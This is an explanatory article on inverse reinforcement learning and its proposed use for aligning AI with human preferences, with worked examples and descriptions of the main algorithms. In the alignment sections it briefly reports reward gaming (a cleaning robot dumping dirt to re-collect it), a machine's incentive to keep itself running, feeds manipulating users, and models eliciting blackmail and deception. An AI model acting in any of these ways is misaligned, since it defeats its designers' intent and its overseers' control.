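# Inverse reinforcement learning as a route to value alignment

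## What is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent may be a person, an animal or another machine. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and so defines what the agent is trying to maximise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng then published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

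Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its name from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies that reward, which is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but harder for most tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older relative in economics, repeats two examples from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues: cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is far from obvious what reward function to write for either. In IRL, someone who can scramble an egg does so, and the machine looks for a reward function that would explain what she did.

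### A walker and two restaurants

IRL researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made one after another. For example, suppose a hungry walker stands in the south-west corner of a grid three squares wide and five deep. A noodle bar is in the south-east corner, two moves east of her, and a vegetarian café is in the north-west corner, four moves north. The effort of each move counts as −1 for her, and a meal counts as 6 at the noodle bar or 10 at the café. The walk ends when she eats.

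| Term | Meaning | For the walker |
|---|---|---|
| State (s) | The situation the agent is in | The square she stands on |
| Action (a) | Something the agent can do there | A move to a neighbouring square |
| Transition probabilities (p) | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | All certain: a move north takes her one square north |
| Reward (r) | The number the agent receives for an action in a state | −1 for each move, plus 6 or 10 on arrival |
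| Discount factor (γ) | How much a reward shrinks with each step of delay | 0.9 |
| Policy (π) | A rule that gives the action, or its probabilities, in every state | "In the western column, go north" |
| Value (V) | The total discounted reward to expect from a state under a policy | Worked out below |

The word "Markov" refers to the transition probabilities. Where the walker ends up next depends on her present square and her move, and not on how she got there. In symbols, the value of a policy π from state s is

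V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the world and in the policy. For the noodle bar the sum is −1 + 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 3.5. For the café it is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × (10 − 1), or about 3.85. So she should walk to the café, though not by much. With a discount factor of 0.8 the totals would be 3.0 and about 2.17, and the same walker with the same tastes would eat noodles.

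Adding up every route becomes hopeless in a large problem. The standard shortcut, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, works backwards from the end:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) available in s.

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The square beside the noodle bar is worth 5, so moving east from the corner is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The square just north of the corner is worth 5.39, so moving north is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5.39, again about 3.85. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. If a computer starts from any guess at the values and applies Bellman's equation repeatedly, the guesses converge on the one correct answer, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

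### Turning the problem round

All of this describes the forward problem, which is to work out behaviour from a known reward. The inverse problem uses the same table, except that the behaviour is given and all or part of the reward is unknown.

Suppose an observer knows the walker's discount factor, the cost of a move and the reward of 6 for noodles, but not what the café is worth to her. He sees her set off north from the corner. If she chooses optimally, the café must be worth at least about 9.5, because otherwise she would have gone east. On another day she starts one square further east, beside the noodle bar, and goes in. The café is five moves away from there, so it can be worth no more than about 13.9. From the two walks, the observer can infer only that the café's worth lies between these two values. In inverse reinforcement learning generally, many rewards fit the same behaviour,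 and this is a serious problem.

Russell stated the task in much these terms. The observer has a model of the physical environment and measures the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances, along with the sensory inputs that reach the agent. From these, the observer has to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. The variety of circumstances matters, as the second walk shows, because the upper limit came from changing the starting point. Russell had more than robots in mind, and his references include work on the energetics of horses' gaits, on foraging bees, and on how firms' demand for labour changes over time.

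Ng and Russell formulated the problem in terms of MDPs and restricted it to observed behaviour that is optimal. They gave two uses for a solution. A machine could learn a skill by watching someone who has it, which is called apprenticeship learning, and scientists could find out what a natural system is optimising.

### Forerunners

Other fields also infer goals from behaviour, and some did so before Russell. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal, meaning that its controller minimises some cost. The field that grew from this question is called inverse optimal control. Economists have had the idea of revealed preference since the 1930s: a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another shows which she prefers. Structural estimation made this idea a statistical method. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in 1973, and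 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987 by studying when a bus-depot manager replaced engines. In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another by inverse planning, in which an onlooker sees an action, assumes that a roughly sensible planner chose it, and infers the goal.

IRL is closely related to work in economics. Rawat and Rust show that one leading IRL method and economists' standard model lead to the same equations under common assumptions. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to something that has not happened yet. In one of the survey's examples, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under a very high tax on new cars. They then calculated that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better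 off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. IRL researchers, by contrast, more often want a reward function to train a machine on.

### Why not just copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is a more direct way than inverse reinforcement learning to make a machine behave like the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation). It treats the demonstrations as training data, with states as inputs and actions as the correct outputs, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. It requires no reward and no theory of what the demonstrator wanted. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as simple, effective and broadly applicable, but also spends several pages on its problems.

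The main trouble is that errors compound. A cloned driver drifts slightly off the human's line and reaches a position that appears rarely or never in the data. Its next action is therefore a worse guess, which takes it further off. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what she would have done in each state it reached, adds her answers to the data and trains again. This helps a good deal, but it requires an expert who will keep answering, and the result still depends on how good her demonstrations are.

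More demonstrations of the old situation do not help when the surroundings change. Suppose roadworks appear, and each attempt to move north now has a one in five chance of failing and leaving the walker where she is. From the corner, holding out for the café is then worth about 2.55, and going to the noodle bar is worth 3.5. A machine that has cloned her earlier walks will still go north from that corner. A machine that has her rewards and accounts for the roadworks can solve the forward problem again and turn east, as she would. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* makes the same point with a car crossing a city. Copied turns are no use at a junction the expert never visited, but a preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. Copying can also fail when a robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, because the best action for her may not be the best one for the robot.

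In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa and colleagues advise asking whether the reward or the policy is the more economical description of a behaviour, and their answer varies with the problem. For a four-legged robot choosing its footholds, it is the reward, and a reward learned on one terrain carries over to others. In other tasks, the demonstrated movements are themselves the simplest description, and learning a reward first gains little. Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), is therefore too strong as a general rule.

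An inferred reward may also fail to transfer to new settings. A reward inferred from city driving may reflect how city traffic moves as well as what the driver wants. Rawat and Rust warn that a car trained on such a reward may do well in town and fail on country roads, which is the same problem IRL was supposed to fix in behavioral cloning. The driving studies they cite are encouraging but don't settle the matter. Lu and colleagues (2023) cut safety failures by 38% when they added reinforcement learning to imitation. This is good evidence that imitation alone leaves something out, but not that an inferred reward would supply it. Zhuang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence, reporting that rewards learned by IRL guided a driving policy well in scenarios absent from its training.

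### Allowing for mistakes

The walker has made no mistakes so far, but real people make them, and a model that assumes perfect choice handles them badly. If the walker once steps east from the corner, an observer who assumes she always chooses perfectly must conclude that the café is worth less than 9.5 to her, however many times she has gone north before. There may then be no reasonable reward that fits all her choices.

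The usual repair is to assume that the agent is softmax-rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a)).

The probability of each action is exp(β Q(s,a)) divided by the sum of this quantity over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the agent becomes a perfect optimiser.

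*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016–2018), gives the example of Tom, who is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The probabilities of a bad, good and spectacular meal are 20%, 60% and 20% at the Italian restaurant, and 5%, 90% and 5% at the French one. The expected value is therefore 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French. The table shows how often Tom would choose the French restaurant at various settings of β, and how often the walker, whose options differ by only 0.35, would go north from her corner.

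| β | Tom chooses French (5.3 against 3.2) | Walker goes north (3.85 against 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 54% |
| 1 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 | 99% | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The model's most useful property, visible across each row, is that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. At β = 2, Tom almost never errs, while the walker takes the worse direction a third of the time because her choice makes little difference. β and Q appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. A value of β therefore means little without a fixed reward scale.

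Evans and colleagues adopt the model because it is simple and mathematically convenient and has some support from experiments on human choice. They acknowledge that it describes only random mistakes, and that much human error is not random. Their example is a man who smokes every day even though he knows the risks and keeps trying to quit.

Even where the formula fits, it has two interpretations. Economists normally assume that Tom makes no mistakes and chooses Italian on evenings when he has a craving for pasta that the observer cannot see. If these hidden whims follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula follows exactly. At β = 1, Tom's average satisfaction, including the whims, is the logarithm of exp(5.3) + exp(3.2), about 5.42, which is more than he would get by always eating French. On the other interpretation, his Italian evenings, 11% of the total,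 are mistakes that lower his average to about 5.07. The frequencies are the same either way, so an observer could not tell which interpretation is true by counting Tom's dinners.

The interpretation also affects the arithmetic when an agent makes a sequence of choices. An agent with whims can expect to have more of them later and to benefit from them, so Bellman's equation gives each future state a value like the 5.42 instead of the value of the single best action. Rawat and Rust point out that an early IRL method, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, instead takes Q from a perfect planner and applies the noise only to the current choice, as if the agent might make a mistake now but expected never to make another. The two versions can give different probabilities for the same walk, so observers who use different versions may infer different rewards.

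## Why did researchers hope it could align machines with human values?

Russell first thought of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a tool for studying animals. As Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible*, his book on keeping control of AI, he and two colleagues wanted in 1997 to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They were stuck because they did not know what reward flies and cockroaches were pursuing. From the mid-2010s he proposed the same tool for a much larger job, which was to give powerful machines goals that people would not come to regret. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

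1. Goals that people write by hand leave out things they care about.
2. A capable optimiser exploits what the goal leaves out.
3. Human behaviour, including what people write, carries evidence of what they care about.
4. So a machine should infer its goal from that evidence, and stay uncertain about it.

### What written goals leave out

Most AI methods take the goal as given. A Markov decision process, for instance, comes with its reward already specified. In Perry's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), the guest, then Russell's doctoral student, described this as a bug in the theory. He said the assumption helped with the mathematics but kept researchers from noticing how much depends on getting the goal right. Hadfield-Menell expects any goal that people program directly to be only correlated with what they want. He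 cites Goodhart's law, from social science, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as test scores stop being a fair guide to ability once someone optimises for them.

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the dirt it collects. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and collecting it again, a flaw that is obvious only in hindsight.

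Russell gave a general reason to expect such trouble in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on the website Edge. When a system optimises for some variables and ignores others, it will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. Suppose the walker from the grid sends a robot to fetch her dinner, with a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for the meal. She does not think to mention the café's flower beds. If a route through the flowers saves one move, the robot takes it, because the reward counts moves but not flowers. The danger grows with ability, since a clumsy robot might never find that route. The qualifier "often" is needed because the harm arises only when sparing the neglected thing would lower the reward, as it would here.

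A wrong goal may also be hard to withdraw. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running because, as Russell (2017) put it in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His favourite example of damage already done is the social media feed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote, so this is better taken as an illustration than as a finding.

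### What behaviour gives away

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that preferences are conceptually linked to behaviour, because it would probably be meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it made no difference to any choice she makes or might make. That seems right, but "might make" includes many choices that nobody has ever faced, and a machine can observe only the choices that people do face.

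Russell's practical reason is that machines would have so much evidence to learn from. Books, films and broadcasts are almost entirely about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley give a little evidence of what people wanted. An alien who explored empty houses and found vases in the middle of tables, never at the edge, could work out that the owners did not want them to fall. People's reactions count as well as their acts. In his answer to a 2015 question from Edge, Russell compares this with customary international law, which rests on what states do when they believe they are obliged to do it. He does not want machines to take the record at face value, since it includes propaganda and fiction. He also notes in the TED talk that books have mostly been about kings, princes and elite white men.

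Language models have since given this premise its best support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in 2019 Russell and other leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. In early 2026, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the magazine that models trained on human text understand them "fairly innately". So human text does contain evidence of human values, and machines can extract it. But these models do so by learning to predict text, without anyone inferring a reward function, so their success does little to support IRL in particular. A model that understands human values also doesn't necessarily act on them, and the same article reports that researchers have elicited blackmail and deception from current systems.

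### Why the machine should stay uncertain

A machine with the right reward function can outperform the people it learned from, which is hard for a machine that only copies them. Carroll counts this as a main advantage of learning a reward. The drawback is that the second premise also applies to a goal the machine has inferred, so optimisation can amplify a small mistake in the learned reward into a catastrophic failure.

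Russell's answer is that the machine should never be quite sure of the goal. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he explains that this uncertainty changes what the machine does only if it can learn more about the goal. Suppose the robot knows that noodles are worth 6 to the walker. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the café's food is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth 2, so the café's food is worth 6.8 on average. If the robot can't learn more, it goes to the café, just as it would if it were certain that the food was worth 6.8.

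Now let the robot ask her first, at a cost of 0.5 for the bother. It will fetch café food if she likes it and noodles if she does not, so it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 0.5 = 7.9.

The uncertain robot therefore asks. A robot certain of 6.8 would see only the drawback of asking, because it would expect her answer to change nothing. Russell and his colleagues built this idea into the assistance game, which models a human and a machine that share one reward function known only to the human.

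Each step of the argument faces difficulties:

| Step | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| Written goals leave things out | Few researchers dispute this for open-ended tasks, but a plan to learn from people also needs hand-written choices, such as whose behaviour counts |
| Optimisers exploit what is missing | The same goes for an inferred reward, so a slightly wrong model of the person may do serious harm |
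| Behaviour carries evidence of values | Many rewards fit the same behaviour, even if the person never errs; if she does err, a mistake can look like an unusual taste |
| The machine should infer the goal and stay uncertain | People's values may not form a reward function at all, and a machine with a wrong model of people can become confident of a wrong answer |

### From a comment to a research centre

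In his 2014 comment, Russell gave the first two premises and called for "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values", but he proposed no method. Later, in his answer to Edge, he named IRL as one possible method. In his example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. He did not expect this to be easy, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. He suggested starting the machine with very broad assumptions about what people might value and making it averse to risk. It would then talk to people at length and explore their literature and history before doing anything serious.

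Funding soon followed. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2016) announced its launch at Berkeley on 29 August, with Russell as its head. Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder with an interest in catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell's other grants at the time came to about $2.1 million, most of it spread over ten years. The funder's list of possible research topics begins with value alignment through IRL from sources such as text and video. It also includes human inconsistency and the limits of human computation, so the founders knew about these problems from the start.

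By January 2017 Russell (2017) was presenting the argument to other researchers as "three simple ideas". They became the three principles of *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the outset, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Russell means these as a guide for researchers, not as laws for a machine to obey. The second and third restate parts of the argument above, and the first adds that the machine has no purposes of its own, not even survival. In the 2017 version he wrote of human "values", but he changed the word to "preferences" because people took "values" to mean morals and asked who would choose them. He uses "preference" in a broader and plainer sense, to mean which of two possible lives a person would rather have if she could watch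 detailed films of both. He imagines a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth, and does not want machines to adopt one ideal set.

Russell has also shifted his emphasis from commercial incentives to regulation as the way to achieve aligned AI. In 2015 he counted commercial incentives among his reasons for optimism. He later gave the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, which he said would put the whole industry out of business. *Human Compatible* still makes this case, but warns that competition also leads companies to cut corners. According to Transformer, Russell said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not arrive without regulation. Companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what society accepts from nuclear reactors.

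Researchers still cite him for IRL as a step towards alignment. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) do so in *Artificial Empathy*, but add that IRL cannot be a complete strategy because it needs data in which someone has already identified the agent and its actions. In the real world, a machine would first have to tell agents from everything else that moves. They made a very small start on this with a 15-by-15 grid, where their system learned to imitate an agent heading for a goal despite a decoy that wandered at random.

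### Would the machine copy people's vices?

Much human behaviour is bad, which is a problem for behavioural cloning because it reproduces whatever the demonstrator does. Russell raises this objection to learning from human behaviour in the TED talk, where he imagines a listener who raids the fridge at night and does not want a robot that does the same. In IRL, however, the machine learns the demonstrator's reward function as information, and the designer separately sets the objective that determines how the machine uses it. If the robot simply adopted the reward function of an owner who wants coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. Russell treats this as a flaw in the simplest version of the plan, and fixes it by giving the robot the permanent objective of serving its owner, so that it learns she wants coffee and makes it for her.

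In *Human Compatible*, Russell also argues that a machine can learn from people's bad conduct without imitating it, just as criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He gives the example of an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children's education. According to Russell, a machine that watches him will learn that he badly wants his children to do well, rather than learn to take bribes, and will look for ways to help that leave nobody else worse off.

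This shows that the machine need not copy what it sees, but it assumes that the machine can trace the bribes to the children's schooling, when greed would explain them just as well. It also assumes that the underlying wish is harmless. Some people want others to suffer, and Russell concedes that machines may need to treat such people differently. In 2017 he suggested a test adapted from Kant, under which a reward function that gives no weight to other people's well-being undermines itself, because if everyone had one, nobody would get much reward. But designers would have to build in this test themselves, and IRL was meant to avoid putting values in by hand.

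Even when everyone is decent, a machine that serves several people has to decide whose preferences come first. Russell jokes about a digital assistant that delays the Secretary-General's plane so that its owner can keep a dinner date with his wife. A robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight might be no better to live with, since it could leave its hungry owner to make his own dinner while it helps people in South Sudan. Russell thinks weighing one person's preferences against another's is probably the hardest part of the problem.

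### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a machine needs to learn depends on what it is for. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two aims. Ambitious value learning seeks a reward function that could guide a very powerful system. The machine would know a person's preferences about the distant future well enough to keep pursuing them after her death. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Narrow value learning seeks only a person's intermediate goals, such as fixing a bug without causing new ones, or arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The machine may correct her errors only if she would recognise them as errors.

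Russell's ambitious definition of a preference covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, but his examples, such as coffee, pizza and the family cat, are mostly narrow. Success with such examples is weak evidence that the ambitious project will work.

One reason is that the same everyday goal can serve many deeper ones. A man who books a meeting for Tuesday shows that he wants the meeting, but he may want it for the money or to please his father. An assistant can manage his calendar without knowing which, but a machine planning the next fifty years of his life would need to know.

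Another reason is that people can check narrow help as they go. The walker can see whether the robot has brought the right dinner, and send it back if not. The ambitious reward has to be right even where there is no behaviour to observe, such as on technologies that do not exist yet. It also has to specify which creatures matter, and how to balance a person's own welfare against that of others. People contradict themselves on much simpler questions. Christiano doubts that any single thing counts as "what I want" in many such cases, and he does not see how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power. Mistakes in the ambitious reward would also do more harm, because the machine could pursue plans quite unlike any its user would have made.

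Christiano nonetheless thinks that safety researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow aim. People's everyday goals include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A machine that had learned these two goals could pursue them ingeniously while helping people work out their deeper values for themselves, so no machine would have to infer the ambitious reward. The machine would need to understand "control" well, because a clever enough system might satisfy a poor definition while leaving people with no real say. Christiano expects this to be easier to learn than a whole system of values, since the machine can keep asking its users questions as circumstances change. But he grants that nobody yet understands very well how narrow learning relates to controlling superintelligent machines.

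## How do the main algorithms recover a reward from behaviour?

A driver can reach work by a free road or a toll road. The toll road saves her 10 minutes and costs 5 dollars, and she takes it on three mornings out of four. An observer who wants to know what time and money are worth to her might assume that her reward for a trip is a weighted sum of the two:

reward = wₜ × minutes saved − wₘ × dollars paid.

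The free road then has a reward of 0. If the driver is softmax-rational with β = 1, her odds of taking the toll road equal the exponential of its reward. Those odds are 3 to 1, so the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10:

10wₜ − 5wₘ = 1.10.

We cannot separate her weight on time from her weight on money by observing only one choice. She may care a little about time and nothing about money (0.11 and 0), or more about both (0.33 and 0.44). Observing the same choice every morning for another year would make the estimate of 1.10 more precise but would not resolve this ambiguity.

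A different choice lets us solve for both weights. On the way home she can take a tunnel that also saves 10 minutes but costs 10 dollars, and she takes it half the time. Even odds mean the tunnel's net reward is 0, so 10wₜ = 10wₘ. The weights are therefore equal, which means a minute is worth a dollar to her, and the morning equation puts each weight at about 0.22.

This example is easy because each trip is a single choice and the observer already knows which two things matter. Most behaviour consists of long sequences of choices, and researchers developed four families of algorithms for that harder case between 2000 and 2010.

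### The linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed an agent who never errs. In the simplest case, the observer also knows the agent's whole policy and has to find rewards that would make that policy optimal.

Their method depends on the fact that, for a fixed policy, values are linear in rewards. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P_π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

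(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The agent's own action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. These conditions are all linear in the reward R, so a computer can use linear programming, a fast and standard technique, to search the rewards that satisfy them.

The trouble is that too many rewards satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added two rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, which The Gradient describes. The programme favours rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next best one, and it subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

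maximise Σ_s [Q(s, π(s)) − the best Q(s,a) among other actions] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

with a cap on the size of each reward. A higher λ leaves fewer states with any reward at all.

These rules can give odd answers. Suppose the driver took the toll road every morning, and the observer limits each weight to between −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the programme makes 10wₜ − 5wₘ as large as possible, which gives wₜ = 1 and wₘ = −1 and implies that she enjoys paying. If the observer applies the penalty to the weights, a λ between 5 and 10 gives wₜ = 1 and wₘ = 0, which implies that she ignores tolls. A λ above 10 makes both weights zero, which implies that she cares about nothing. The inferred preferences change with the observer's choice of λ, even though her behaviour is the same.

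The real driver varies her route, which is a worse problem. A perfect chooser would take both roads only if they were equally good to her. That would require 10wₜ = 5wₘ in the mornings and 10wₜ = 10wₘ in the evenings. Only zero weights satisfy both, so including her occasional free-road trips loses everything the other trips reveal.

An observer also rarely has the whole policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that recordings of real traffic are available, but a table of what a driver would do in every situation is not. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories. It starts with a random policy and finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms that policy by the most. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies the demonstrator is compared with, and repeats. Ng and Russell demonstrated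 their algorithms only on simple problems, but the later methods kept this loop.

### Matching what the demonstrator gets

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They wanted a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator, and showed that this doesn't require knowing what she values.

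They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a driving robot, the features might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) stands for the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

If a machine's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E, then for any true weights w* of total size at most 1,

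|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

On an average morning, the driver saves 7.5 minutes and pays $3.75. A machine that matches both averages gets the same average reward as she does, whether she values a minute at one dollar or ten.

The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of limited size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
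3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the commute example, the algorithm can start with a policy that always takes the free road, saving no minutes and paying no dollars. The weights that best separate the driver from this policy reward both saving time and paying money, so the next policy always takes the toll road. No weights can then put the driver ahead of both policies, because her averages for minutes saved and dollars paid lie on the straight line between theirs, three quarters of the way to the toll-road policy. The algorithm stops and mixes the two, choosing the toll road on each trip with probability three quarters. The machine now takes the toll road as often as the driver does, but the only reward the algorithm computed treats paying the toll as a benefit. Abbeel and Ng say that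 their guarantee covers performance and not the recovered reward.

They also proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. With k features, it suffices to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ. This is a very cautious figure. One of their experiments had 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, so that no policy could earn more than 100. To guarantee coming within 10 of the demonstrator with 95% probability, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment itself, on a 128-by-128 grid where three moves in ten went astray at random, a handful brought the machine close to the expert. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The comparison is slightly generous to the algorithm, because it counts the best policy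 on the final list, and a user without the true reward could not be sure of picking that one.

Their better-known experiment used a simulated motorway. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and they chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

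| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, machine | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

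The learned weights make sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. One driver ignored other cars and crashed as often as another who left the verge to hit them, yet the collision weight learned from the first is close to zero. Collision rates alone could not distinguish these two drivers, but other features, such as time spent in each lane, could. The machine matched some behaviour less closely. The demonstrator who aimed for other cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the machine that learned from that style spent 32%.

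Abbeel and Ng's method depends on someone choosing the right features. If the true reward includes something the features miss, the machine's loss grows with the size of the missing part. A machine that only matches the demonstrator will also repeat her mistakes at the rate she makes them. Many different policies can produce the same feature expectations, and which one the method returns depends on how the search happens to run.

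### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Both of these methods return a single answer without showing how many others would have done. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and giving each a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any behaviour comes in. Bayes' theorem then updates it:

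P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(α Q*(s,a;R)) / Z_s.

The product has one factor for each observed choice, given by the softmax formula with α in place of β, Q* in place of Q and Z_s as the denominator. A mistake now counts against a reward without ruling it out, so the evidence remains usable despite the driver's free-road trips.

Suppose the observer considers only three pairs of weights for her and initially thinks them equally likely. The table shows how his beliefs change when she takes the tunnel on exactly half of the evenings.

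| Weights on time and money | Chance of toll road | Chance of tunnel | Belief after mornings only | After 8 evenings | After 20 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0 | 75% | 75% | 33% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.22 and 0.22 | 75% | 50% | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.33 and 0.44 | 75% | 25% | 33% | 19% | 5% |

The mornings teach him nothing about which pair is right, however many he watches. The evenings do, and the table shows how fast.

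The average of the three pairs, weighted by his beliefs, is 0.22 and 0.22 in every column. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine that has to choose a policy now does best by acting on this average reward. A machine with the beliefs in the fourth column would therefore drive exactly like one with the beliefs in the last. This generalises Russell's point about the robot that fetches dinner.

The prior lets the observer include what he already knows about the reward. A Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, suits a world where few states matter. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear programme amounts to choosing the most probable reward under such a prior, when the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal. In a test on small adventure games, they recovered the rewards more accurately with a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards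 than with priors that lacked this knowledge. A poor prior would presumably make the recovered rewards less accurate, and nobody knows what a good prior for human values looks like.

When there are too many candidate rewards to list, Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the computer proposes a small change to the current reward. It accepts the change if the new reward is more probable than the old one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. Over a long walk, the share of time spent near each reward approximates that reward's probability. The constant that would make the probabilities sum to 1 cancels out of the ratio, so the computer never has to calculate it.

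The authors prove that, with a uniform prior, the walk settles after a number of steps that grows with about the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They don't consider this a real restriction, because scaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change the optimal policy. But smaller rewards with the same α imply a more careless demonstrator. If α rises to compensate, the bound becomes exponential in the number of states, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks for demonstrators who choose well.

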